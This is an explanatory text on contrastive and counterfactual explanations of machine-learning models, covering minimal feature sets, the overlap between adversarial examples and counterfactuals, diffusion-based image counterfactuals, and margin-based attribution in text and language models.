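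The contrastive sets gave understandable reasons for some mistakes. When VGG19 classified deer as cars, erasing any one of "traffic", "parking", "van" or "bus" changed the class of every such image. Erasing "civic" changed the class of 75 per cent of the trucks that ResNet18 misclassified. Other results were stranger. For example, "fairy" and "coal" were among the leading explanations for CLIP's recognition of farmland.

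The speed comes from assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Without this assumption, proving that a set is abductive would require checking every combination of the other concepts. Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. For abductive sets, the prediction stayed the same in 53 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the network and the group of images, so these sets do not strictly guarantee the prediction.

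Canizales and colleagues prove that the definition of a contrastive set does not need this assumption. They conclude that violations cannot affect the algorithms, but their faster search can then miss a smaller set because it shrinks sets by removing one concept at a time. Suppose erasing three concepts together changes the class, and so does erasing the first alone, but erasing any two does not. The search would stop at all three.

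The translation also introduces errors. In one test on VGG19, mapping the network's values into CLIP's space and back lowered the measured strength of "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44, before the program had erased anything. Erasing a concept from the translated values may not affect the prediction in the same way as erasing it from the network's original values.

### Networks that make the smallest set easier to find

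Another approach is to restrict the network so that proofs take less computation. Bassan and colleagues study neural additive models, which use a separate small network for each feature and add up the results. The loan formula has the same structure, with a multiplication in place of each small network. Because the results are added, a verifier can compute how much each feature could reduce the margin without considering the others.

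Suppose the margin is 5 and four features could reduce it by at most 4, 3, 2 and 2. Fixing the two features with the largest reductions leaves a possible reduction of 4, so the prediction cannot change. Fixing only one feature would not be enough. A method that frees features one at a time might free the largest first and then have to keep the other three fixed. That set is subset-minimal but has one more feature than necessary. The same ranking also gives a smallest contrastive set, since the two largest features together could reduce the margin by 7.

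Bassan and colleagues rank the features in parallel, then use binary search to find how many to fix. On a breast cancer data set, their method took 36 seconds and found sets averaging 4 features, while the usual one-at-a-time method took over ten minutes and found sets averaging about 16. On FICO HELOC, a home-loan data set, their sets were also smaller (5.6 features, compared with 9.5 or 15.6 for the one-at-a-time method, depending on the feature order) but took longer to find.

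They also tried replacing each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, which took only 5 to 7 seconds per explanation. But only 31 per cent of the resulting sets on one credit data set, and 25 per cent on HELOC, guaranteed the output. Sampling missed some of the lowest points of the small networks' curves, so some sets seemed to guarantee the output when they didn't.

Additive models sum separate contributions, so they cannot represent a rule such as "savings or a guarantor" exactly, though they can sometimes reproduce its decisions. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow some parts of the model to depend on several features together. They prove that finding the smallest abductive set is then as hard, in the worst case, as it is for an unrestricted network, even if each part uses only a small, fixed number of features.

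They identify two ways around this. The first works when the features split into small groups that do not interact, so the program can treat each group like a single feature in an additive model. The second requires a stronger guarantee, which must hold even if each part of the model uses its own worst value for a shared feature. For example, if a feature contributes −2 and 3 to two parts at one value, and 3 and −2 at another, the total is always 1. The stronger test would add the two worst contributions to get −4 and require that feature to be fixed, although it could safely vary.

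Refaeli and colleagues tested both on nine data sets. With small separate groups, their sets were smaller on average than those from one-at-a-time methods on all nine. For HELOC, their sets contained 21 per cent of the features and took about 12 minutes to find, compared with at least 55 per cent and 50 minutes for the one-at-a-time methods. The method was slower than at least one rival on the California Housing and Diabetes data sets. With the stronger guarantee, it was faster on eight of the nine data sets but produced the smallest sets on only four. Allowing interactions among four features made the model for a bike-sharing data set slightly more accurate, but the search no longer finished for every input.

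## Why a minimal change can be an adversarial example

The smallest change that makes an image classifier switch classes is often too faint to see. Security researchers had been producing such changes since 2014, before anyone proposed using them as explanations. An adversarial example is an input that resembles a real one but that a model misclassifies, usually because someone altered it to cause the error. An attacker finds one by searching for an input close to the original that the model assigns to another class. Wachter and colleagues solve the same optimisation problem to explain a refused loan, and they described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name".

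### Ten thousand small changes

Suppose a single-layer classifier labels a photograph of 10,000 pixels as either "cat" or "dog". Each pixel's brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and its weight in the margin of "cat" over "dog" is either 0.01 or −0.01. The margin for this photograph is 0.5, so the probability of "cat" is 62 per cent.

We now darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative weight, each by 0.01. Each change lowers the margin by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1. The margin is now −0.5, and the output is "dog" with a probability of 62 per cent. No pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of the range from black to white, so the two photographs look the same. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically changing the margin by about 0.01.

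The altered photograph is 1 unit away by straight-line distance. We could lower the margin by the same amount by changing as few as 100 pixels, but we would have to switch each one between black and white, and the result would be 10 units away. A real photograph of a dog whose pixels all differed from the original by 0.3 would be 30 units away. A search for the nearest counterfactual will therefore find the invisible change before it finds a photograph of a dog.

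Deep networks are not linear, but they are vulnerable too, and researchers disagree about why. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes the rival theories. Szegedy and colleagues thought that adversarial examples lie in improbable regions that the training and test data do not cover. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the near-linearity of many networks, which lets small effects add up as they do above. Tanay and Griffin replied that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for this vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks learn patterns that predict the class but that people do not use.

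Freiesleben also explains why the problem is worse for photographs than for loan applications. Realistic photographs make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels, and photographs of different classes are far apart. The nearest input on the other side of the decision boundary is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data.

### What separates an attack from an explanation

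Wachter and colleagues thought that adversarial examples were poor explanations because attackers change too many features and produce images that could not occur in reality. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. In one study, changing a single pixel, the sparsest possible change, fooled a network in most cases. Other researchers have printed adversarial images, photographed them with cheap cameras and still fooled the network.

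Browne and Swift conclude that the two computations are equivalent and that the difference is whether people can say what the change means. An applicant can understand "your income was too low", but the redness of one pixel doesn't explain to anyone why a picture shows a building. They suggest that hidden neurons could provide this meaning. If we knew that a neuron responded to hubcaps, we could say that the output would have been "car" had that neuron's activation been 0.87 instead of 0.32. But many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, or to nothing that people can identify.

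A change with a clear meaning can still be an attack. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. Browne and Swift's criterion would rightly count this as an explanation, because it shows that the model favors applicants with more pets. But the criterion doesn't distinguish honest changes from dishonest ones.

Freiesleben's own criterion for distinguishing adversarial examples from counterfactuals is the true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas the new prediction for a counterfactual can be right or wrong. Suppose a perfect classifier labels a handwritten digit "3". The most similar image that it labels "9" is a counterfactual, but that image really shows a 9, so it isn't an adversarial example. Since this classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, the two can't be the same.

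He adds that an attack works as long as the altered input is close enough to the original, but a counterfactual must be the closest one available. Otherwise it may include irrelevant changes, like the larger shoes in the earlier loan example.

The invisible change to the cat photograph meets both definitions. It is an adversarial example because the photograph still shows a cat, so "dog" is a misclassification. It is also a counterfactual because it is the smallest change that produces that output. Freiesleben accepts that the categories overlap, and also requires a counterfactual explanation to be understandable to a person, a position close to Browne and Swift's.

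The idea of a true label is also hard to apply to loans. Browne and Swift point out that a prediction about a photograph can be true or false, while a lender's decision determines whether the applicant gets the money. We could use repayment as the true label, but nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

We also should not discard every counterfactual that the model misclassifies. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of faces in which a copyright tag in the corner was correlated with smiling. If adding the tag to a photograph of a serious face changes the output to "smiling", the new output is wrong, but the change shows that the network wrongly relies on the tag.

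Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, ask when the two kinds of method return the same answer. They prove that the method of Wachter and colleagues matches two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, if the score is linear near the input, distance is straight-line and the settings put each result exactly on the boundary. DeepFool's change to the input is

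−score ÷ (sum of squared weights) × weights

For the refused applicant at (1, 1), whose score is −5, this gives 5 ÷ 25 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8). This is the smallest straight-line change to the loan application, so software designed to fool the lender's model would produce the same change that an explanation would recommend to the applicant.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared methods on neural networks trained on income and bail data, ranking the features by how much each method changed them. The rankings correlated at 0.92 to 1.00 between explanation methods and attacks of the same type, and at 0.63 to 0.74 between methods of different types. The researchers ask whether lenders who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. The model is tricked if an applicant lies about their savings but not if they really save more, although the figures on the form would be the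 same. The experiments covered only tabular data, so they do not show how often the methods coincide on images.

### Whether an invisible change explains the model

The invisible change is arguably a good explanation of the cat classifier. The output would have been "dog" with those pixel values, and the classifier does add up thousands of tiny effects. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, networks also use faint patterns to classify ordinary photographs, so a counterfactual that changed only the ears and whiskers would leave those patterns out.

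The change is accurate as an explanation, but it isn't very informative about this photograph. In the linear classifier, the same pattern of darker and brighter pixels moves every cat photograph towards "dog", and only the strength needed varies. The loan model has the same limitation, since the smallest change that would get a refused applicant approved is always in the direction (3, 4). Applicants can at least understand that change.

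In a deep network, the change may also exploit a local quirk that is a poor guide to how the network usually behaves. Bender and colleagues test for this by training a copy, with different starting weights, to imitate the original network, then checking whether the altered image also changes the copy's prediction. DiME, a 2022 method that uses an image generator, changed the original network's prediction for 88.5 per cent of the faces in the copyright-tag experiment. Only 12.4 per cent of those changes also changed the copy's prediction.

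An explanation that fails on the copy can still be faithful to the original network, because it may describe a quirk of that network. But a developer would learn little from it about which features the network responds to in other faces.

### Staying close to real inputs

Most remedies try to make the altered input plausible. Researchers call the set of realistic inputs the data manifold, which they picture as a thin surface running through the much larger space of possible inputs. One option is to penalise or forbid inputs far from it, as the autoencoder term in the Contrastive Explanations Method does. Another is to search only among realistic inputs. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, describe a method of this second kind called REVISE, which works roughly as follows:

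1. Train a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can also generate new images from short codes.
2. Convert the original image into its code.
3. Adjust the code, rather than the pixels, until the classifier assigns the reconstructed image to the foil.

A good generator rarely produces adversarial noise, because it has learned to produce images like those it was trained on. But Bender and colleagues note that a classifier's local quirks also occur among realistic images, so a small, plausible edit can still exploit one.

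The simplest way to guarantee a plausible input is to use a real one. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* uses the nearest training example whose label differs from the prediction. Of the successful loan applicants at (1, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 0.5), the one at (1, 3) is nearest to our refused applicant. That applicant's finances are real, but they are 2 units away, while the smallest change is 1 unit. Matching them would take 2 more units of savings, when just over 1.25 would be enough. With photographs, the nearest real example may differ from the original in every pixel, which makes it hard to see which differences matter.

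This method can also return an invalid counterfactual. It selects an example by its recorded label, but the model may misclassify that example and give it the same output as the original. Checking the model's prediction for the example would fix this. The paper also proposes withholding explanations where there is too little training data, which would exclude some regions where adversarial examples are likely.

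A compromise is to build the altered image from parts of real ones. Freiesleben cites a 2019 method by Goyal and colleagues that finds the regions responsible for the difference by using a second photograph, which the network assigns to the foil. In outline, the program tries replacing each region of the original with a region of the second photograph, keeps the swap that helps the foil most, and repeats until the prediction changes. Every piece is realistic, although the combination may not be. Hesse and colleagues' objection also applies, since every swap removes something and adds something.

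### Making the classifier less sensitive

Another approach is to reduce the network's sensitivity. In adversarial training, a program alters each training image to make the network fail, and the network learns to give the correct class anyway. This makes the network less likely to rely on thousands of tiny weights. If only 100 pixels in the cat classifier had any weight, at 0.1 or −0.1 each, shifting every pixel by 0.01 would move the margin by 0.1 instead of 1, so an attacker would need a more visible change.

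*Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains a model so that its counterfactuals become more plausible, as measured by their distance from real examples of the foil. Training reduced this distance by about 6 per cent for handwritten digits, about 10 per cent for three real tabular data sets and almost 60 per cent for a simple artificial one. It had no significant effect on two other tabular data sets. The method is useful to a developer who can still change the model, but a person asking about a decision already made needs an explanation of the model that made it.

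Bender and colleagues' Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) leaves the original network unchanged and trains a stand-in to imitate it, using adversarial training and other techniques that smooth out local irregularities. The search follows the stand-in's gradients but stops only when the original network's prediction changes. In the copyright-tag experiment, SCE changed the prediction for 94 per cent of faces, and all of those changes also worked on the separate copy.

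That test suits SCE because SCE already searches with an imitation of the original network. An earlier method, ACE, did better on ordinary faces without tags. It changed the "smiling" prediction for 99 per cent of images, compared with 81 per cent for SCE, and a larger share of ACE's changes worked on the copy.

### Diffusion models and the benchmarks of 2026

The leading visual methods now use diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model is a generator that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in stages. DiME and its successors use one like this:

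1. Add noise to the original photograph, enough to hide its details but not its overall composition.
2. Remove a little of the noise with the diffusion model.
3. Estimate what the finished image would look like and run the classifier on it.
4. Nudge the noisy image in the direction that favours the foil.
5. Repeat until the noise is gone.

DiME is slow because it must finish removing the noise every time the classifier needs an image. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) confines the edits to regions that matter to the decision and reports a speed-up of more than 30 times.

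Two later methods from the same university are *FiRe* and *CLEAR* (both Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *FiRe* keeps the image at a single noise level of 40 per cent and uses a generator that can predict a clean image in one step. It stops as soon as the foil's probability reaches 85 per cent. *CLEAR* instead edits a compressed version of the image, then pastes the original pixels back outside the edited region.

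The table compares these methods on the standard task of making a classifier switch between "smiling" and "not smiling" on celebrity portraits. It also includes RCSB, a 2025 method that restricts edits to a chosen region. The flip rate is the percentage of images whose prediction changes to the foil, so it measures validity. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a set of altered images differs statistically from real ones, and sFID is a version that gives less credit for unchanged areas. Lower is better for both. A separate network counts how many other facial attributes changed.

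| Method | FID | sFID | Other attributes changed | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 97.0 |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 20.0 | 1.22 | 98.9 |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 18.1 | 1.41 | 99.4 |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 17.4 | 1.30 | 99.6 |
| FiRe | 1.98 | 17.9 | 1.22 | 99.9 |

FiRe produced 1,000 altered faces in about six minutes, a third of the time MaskDiME took, but its generator first needed up to 20 hours of training for each data set. CLEAR uses existing generators and was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME. FiRe also removed pacemakers from chest X-rays, with a flip rate of 100 per cent. Its FID was 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME.

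Larger changes are harder to make. When the task was to turn sorrel horses into zebras or the reverse, DiME's flip rate fell to zero. CLEAR's flip rate was 99.9 per cent, with an FID of 24.3. RCSB's images were much more realistic, with an FID of 8.0, but its flip rate was lower, at 94.7 per cent.

These scores improve when a method leaves most of the picture unchanged. Stopping early improved FiRe's FID on smiles from 3.47 to 1.98 without affecting the flip rate, and pasting the original pixels back improved CLEAR's FID from 3.52 to 2.18. An invisible adversarial change barely alters the picture, so it would probably have an excellent FID and a flip rate close to 100 per cent. A method can therefore do well on both measures without showing which features the classifier relies on.

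### When the generator supplies the meaning

A generator can make an explanation plausible by adding features that the classifier never used. Suppose that every zebra in a data set has stripes and an upright mane, and that no horse has either. One network recognises zebras only by their stripes and another only by their manes, and neither makes any mistakes. To explain why each network labelled a picture "horse" rather than "zebra", the generator produces the nearest plausible zebra, which has both stripes and an upright mane. Both networks therefore get the same explanation, although the mane is irrelevant to the first network and the stripes are irrelevant to the second.

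*Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations (2020)* proves the general point. It counts an altered input as plausible if the input is probable enough among real members of the foil class. A perfect classifier assigns all such inputs to the foil, so the search doesn't need the classifier, and the explanation describes the data instead. In the zebra example, we could tell the networks apart by restoring the altered animal's horse mane and leaving the stripes, but the method would rule out that animal as implausible.

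Real classifiers influence the result somewhat because they make mistakes, but the generator can still dominate. Altmeyer and colleagues used three methods to alter a handwritten 9 so that the same network would classify it as a 7. The network assigned a high probability to "7" each time. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the 9, and another method that used no generator returned something like an adversarial example. Only REVISE produced a convincing 7, and its generator had learned separately what a 7 looks like.

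Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define faithfulness by comparing counterfactuals with what the classifier has learned. They start with random pixels and repeatedly adjust them to raise the logit of "7", adding a little noise at each step. Many runs give a set of images that the network treats as typical 7s. A counterfactual is more faithful the closer it is to these images, and more plausible the closer it is to real 7s. Their method, ECCCo, looks for a nearby image with a high logit for the foil and low uncertainty about the class. Because it uses no generator, its counterfactuals look realistic only if the network has learned what realistic examples look like.

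This definition is demanding because a classifier only has to tell 7s from other digits, which it can do accurately without having learned what a whole 7 looks like. An unrecognisable counterfactual may therefore reflect how people train classifiers in general rather than a fault in this one. A counterfactual can also resemble the network's typical 7s without showing what decided the prediction for a particular 9.

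CLEAR measures the conflict between generator and classifier by comparing, at each step, the direction of the generator's next move with that of the classifier's push towards the foil. Where the two oppose each other, it weakens the opposing part of the push. Suppose the push has a length of 1, of which 0.2 points directly against the generator's move. CLEAR keeps 60 per cent of that opposing part, or 0.12, and all of the rest. If the opposing part is 0.5 or more, CLEAR removes it completely.

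On the smiling task, keeping every opposing part gave a flip rate of 99.7 per cent but doubled the FID to 4.47. Removing them all lowered the flip rate to 95.6 per cent. The conflict causes unnatural edits, as Zeng and colleagues say, but it also occurs where the classifier gives a high score to something the generator rates as unrealistic. A person checking the classifier for faults would want to see those cases.

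Bender and colleagues argue that an ugly image that reveals what the classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that does not. They tested this by using counterfactuals to repair faulty networks. A simulated user who knew the correct answers reviewed the altered images, and the researchers retrained the network on the corrected data. In the copyright-tag experiment, retraining with SCE's images removed 69.6 per cent of the network's errors on faces without the misleading tags, compared with 37.8 per cent for ACE and 3.0 per cent for DiME, although DiME had changed far more predictions than ACE. On microscope slides of tissue, where the network had confused signs of cancer with differences between hospitals, retraining with SCE's images removed only 22 per cent of the errors. Retraining might remove fewer errors with a real user, who would not know all the correct answers.

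## Attributing the difference between two outputs

We can also answer a why-not question without looking at other inputs, by measuring how much each part of the actual input contributed to the margin of the fact over the foil. In a single-layer network, the weights give these contributions directly, as they did for the four-pixel image. In deeper networks, researchers have to estimate the contributions, and may do so for words, visual concepts or the network's own components.

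### From probabilities to margins

The sum that softmax divides by is the same for every class, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another:

probability of P ÷ probability of Q = e^(logit of P − logit of Q) = e^margin

The margin is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a contribution of c to the margin multiplies the ratio by eᶜ. Suppose a feature such as drooping ears adds 4 to the logit of "beagle", 4 to "foxhound" and 1 to "ridgeback". Its contribution is 4 − 4 = 0 for "why beagle rather than foxhound?" and 4 − 1 = 3 for "why beagle rather than ridgeback?" The ears multiply the odds of beagle against ridgeback by about 20 (e³) but don't change its odds against foxhound. An ordinary attribution for "beagle" would give the ears a score of 4 whatever the foil.

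Probabilities are harder to divide up, because the same contribution can change them by very different amounts. With two classes, raising the margin from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50 to 73 per cent, but raising the margin from 5 to 6 raises the probability only from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including a measure such as the logit difference for this reason. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers swapped internal values between runs of the language model GPT-2 XL to see where it recalls facts. The end of the subject's name looked more important when they measured the effect by probability than by logit difference.

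If the question about the four-pixel image is just "why chicken?", we have to combine the foils. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), a heat-map method, subtracts the mean of the other logits, their maximum or the logarithm of their summed exponentials. With logits of 2.2 for chicken, 1.0 for cat and 0.3 for dog, the result is 1.55, 1.2 or 0.8. The last is the log of the odds of chicken against everything else (0.69 to 0.31). *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) notes that explaining the softmax probability also contrasts a class with the others. Each foil counts in proportion to its probability, so here cat would count about twice as much as dog.

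### Keeping only what separates two labels

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, remove shared evidence from the last hidden layer of a text classifier. Suppose that layer has the values h = (2, 3, 1), and that the weights are (2, 1, 0) for the fact and (2, 0, 1) for the foil. The logits are 7 and 5, so the margin is 2. Subtracting the foil's weights from the fact's gives the direction u = (0, 1, −1), which separates the two labels. The method then projects h onto that direction:

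C(h) = (u · h ÷ u · u) × u

Here u · h is 3 − 1 = 2 and u · u is also 2, so the result is (0, 1, −1). The first value, which added 4 to both logits, is now 0. The logits are now 1 and −1, which are still 2 apart.

The projection doesn't show which words mattered. To find out, Jacovi and colleagues mask a word, or erase a concept such as gender by removing every direction in the layer from which a linear classifier could recover it. They then measure how far the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil falls. If the share falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.3. The share depends only on the margin, which the projection preserves, so the score would be the same without the projection. The score is contrastive because it ignores all the other labels.

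They first planted artificial tokens (words or pieces of words) that revealed the label, and the method found them. They then turned to a classifier that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral. Such classifiers are known to use the shortcut of answering "entails" when the sentences share most of their words. Erasing this overlap lowered the share of "entails" by 0.433 against "neutral" but by only 0.006 against "contradicts". That fits the data, where 30 per cent of high-overlap pairs were contradictions and only 7 per cent were neutral. The shortcut therefore helps to explain why the classifier answered "entails" rather than "neutral", but explains almost nothing about why it did not answer "contradicts".

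The other classifier assigned biographies to 27 professions. Erasing gender had the largest effect on "why paralegal rather than attorney?", with a score of 0.804, followed by "why professor rather than teacher?" at 0.225. In the data, 9 per cent of paralegals and 62 per cent of attorneys were men. But when Jacovi and colleagues masked names and pronouns instead, the average score for paralegal rather than attorney was only 0.105. The score may have been lower because other words also reveal gender, or because the erasure removed more than gender. If nearly all paralegals are women, a direction that separates women from men will probably carry some information about the job.

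A low score is also hard to interpret. The erasure removes only what a linear classifier can find in the last layer, so earlier layers may have used the concept even if erasing it from the last layer has no effect.

### Why "barking" and not "crying"

A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands of candidates, so "why this word?" combines many questions. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution mostly highlights "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next but not why the verb is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". Contrasting "barking" with "crying" highlights "dog", and contrasting it with "walking" highlights "stop".

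They adapted three existing scores by applying them to the margin instead of the predicted word's output alone:

- **Gradient norm** adds up the absolute rates at which the margin changes with each number that represents a word. It shows how sensitive the margin is to the word, but not which output the word favours.
- **Gradient × input** multiplies each rate by the number itself before adding, so the total can be positive or negative.
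- **Erasure** sets a word's numbers to zero and records how far the margin falls. If erasing "dog" lowered the logit of "barking" by 3 and that of "crying" by 0.5, its score would be 2.5.

Yin and Neubig tested these scores on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines which of two words is correct. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". The contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word higher than the ordinary scores did, and some ordinary scores did no better than random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) later reported a method that matched the grammatical evidence even more closely. These tests assume that a model relies on the word a grammarian would choose, so they could penalise a score that correctly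 identified a different cue.

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the explanations helped people predict GPT-2's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had assigned the higher probability. They answered 4,000 questions. GPT-2 was right in half of them, so knowing the correct word was not enough to predict its choice.

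| Explanation shown | Correct guesses (%) | When GPT-2 was right (%) | When GPT-2 was wrong (%) | Rated useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Yin and Neubig report that the gains in accuracy from the contrastive versions were statistically significant after allowing for differences between participants and between word pairs, but the gains are small. With about 800 answers in each row, an improvement of 1.5 or 1.6 percentage points amounts to 12 or 13 more correct guesses. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when people most need an explanation, participants still did little better than chance. The clearest difference is in how often participants found the erasure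 scores useful.

Reading a separate explanation for each of tens of thousands of foils is impractical, so Yin and Neubig took 10,000 common words as foils and grouped those for which GPT-2 relied on similar context. When the predicted word was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "hers" and similar words. When it was "page", one group was mostly plural nouns. Many of the contrasts therefore reduce to a few questions, such as why the pronoun was masculine or why the noun was singular.

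### When the foil makes little difference

Naming a foil does not always change the explanation much. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) compared contrastive and ordinary attributions for several text classifiers. When the only classes were positive and negative reviews, the two kinds of score had a correlation above 0.99. We would expect this if the two logits are roughly negatives of each other, because subtracting one from the other then only doubles the scores.

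With five medical professions, the correlation was about 0.9 for RoBERTa models, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5 models. Eberle and colleagues also asked people to mark the words that showed why somebody was, for example, a surgeon, or a surgeon rather than a physician. People marked an average of eight words for the plain question and four for the contrastive one. But agreement between the two groups was about as high as agreement within each group, and both kinds of attribution matched people's choices equally well.

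Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. But people who answer "why surgeon?" may already have other professions in mind, so that naming one only narrows the answer. A dentist and a psychologist have much less in common than a beagle and a foxhound, and the researchers expect the foil to matter more where there are hundreds of similar labels, or where a model generates text.

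### Contrasting concepts in images

For similar classes of image, methods such as *Finer-CAM* (2025) highlight the regions that tell them apart. But a highlighted snout could matter for its shape, its colour or its texture. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, instead divide the margin among visual concepts that a program extracts automatically. Their method has four steps:

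1. Run images of the target class through the network and record the values in a late layer.
2. Find ten patterns that, added together in different amounts, approximately reproduce those values. These are the concepts, and people work out what each one means by looking at example image crops.
3. Calculate how much of each concept the image contains.
4. Increase all the amounts together from zero to their actual levels. For each concept, average the rate at which the margin changes along the way and multiply it by the concept's amount.

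The last step uses integrated gradients. If the rest of the network is linear, the rate is constant and the calculation is simple. Suppose an image contains 2 units of a "drooping ears" concept, and each unit adds 2 to the beagle logit, 2 to the foxhound logit and 0.5 to the ridgeback logit. The concept then adds 4, 4 and 1 in total, which gives the same contrasts of 0 and 3 as before.

Visser and colleagues applied this to a network trained on ImageNet. One concept that was important for "beagle" in general did much less to separate beagles from English foxhounds. Another counted in favour of the foxhound, although it came from images of beagles. They also split each score into its effects on the two logits. Several concepts raised both logits strongly, so their effects partly cancelled out, which made the pair hard to tell apart. More concepts separated beagles from Rhodesian ridgebacks,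 which the network confuses with beagles less often.

In a test on 202 pairs of ImageNet classes, deleting the two concepts ranked highest for each pair moved the margin in the predicted direction more than deleting random concepts did. This ranking also did better than a standard ranking of concepts by their importance to the target class, especially for concepts that favoured the foil. A standard ranking is least informative for those concepts because it does not indicate which of the two classes a concept helps.

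This is useful evidence that the ranking is faithful to the network, but the test measures nearly the same thing as the score. If the remaining layers are linear, a concept's score equals the amount the margin would fall if we set that concept's amount to zero. Visser and colleagues reduced this overlap by also deleting concepts from the network's original values rather than from the approximate reconstruction. They advise against relying on the scores' exact sizes, because the reconstruction loses information.

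A further test on 12 target classes measured whether deleting concepts affected only the pair being compared. For beagle and foxhound, deleting concepts also changed the evidence for dogs in general. The effect became more specific to the pair as the foil became less like a beagle. The concepts that best separate two similar breeds therefore partly reflect dogs in general, so a high score does not mean that a concept belongs to only one of the breeds.

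### Altered inputs, baselines and interactions

None of these methods produces an altered input. If drooping ears contribute 3 to beagle's margin of 8 over ridgeback, removing that contribution would still leave beagle ahead by 5. The scores don't show what else would have to change for ridgeback to win, or whether a real dog could look that way.

Scores also depend on a baseline, as a pertinent positive does. Erasure compares a word with a row of zeros, which may not represent a missing word. Visser and colleagues use an image with none of the ten concepts as their baseline, but there may be no real image like that. Their concepts also come from images of the target class, so a marking found only on foxhounds might have no concept of its own. The explanation then could not include the marking's absence, even if that were the best reason why the output was not "foxhound".

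Interactions cause a different problem, because a score for each part cannot show that two parts have an effect only in combination. For example, the lender approves anyone with a job and either savings or a guarantor, with a margin of 1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal. For an applicant with all three, erasing the job lowers the margin by 2. Erasing only the savings or only the guarantor has no effect, so each scores zero, even though erasing both would lead to a refusal. The formal methods would list savings and guarantor together as a contrastive set.

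Integrated gradients divides the whole change in the margin among the features, but this can hide interactions between them. If two features add 2 to the margin only when both are present, and their effect is proportional to the product of their amounts, each gets a score of 1. They would get the same scores if each added 1 independently.

### The margin inside language models

Researchers also use the margin to study which components of a language model produce a word. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running total for each token as a long list of numbers. Attention heads add information from other positions in the text, and MLP layers add the results of further calculations. The logits come from the final total after rescaling, so the margin splits into one contribution from each component. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traces these contributions back through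 the network.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) tested a model with four billion parameters on labelling a new sentence after seeing examples labelled with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. With twelve examples, the average margin of the right label was 0.68, which makes the right label about twice as probable as the wrong one. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 to this margin, and attention in the nine layers before them contributed 0.14.

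The earlier attention heads matter far more than that figure suggests, because they fetch the label that later components write out. Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts that called for opposite labels. Copying the outputs of just 20 earlier heads from one prompt to the other reproduced about 60 per cent of the difference in the margin. Splitting the margin credits the last component that wrote the answer, even though the answer may have come from an earlier one.

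The baseline problem appears here too. To check whether a chosen set of heads was enough for the task, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages. When the averages came from ordinary text, the margin became negative and the chosen heads did no better than random ones. A slightly larger set kept about 60 per cent of the margin with averages from closely matched prompts.

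In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the margin to investigate language models' mistakes on four standard tests. The fact was the first wrong token, and the foil was a token that would have led to a correct response. In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and a small model wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against writing one. It hardly did in the small model, but it clearly did in a larger model from the same family.

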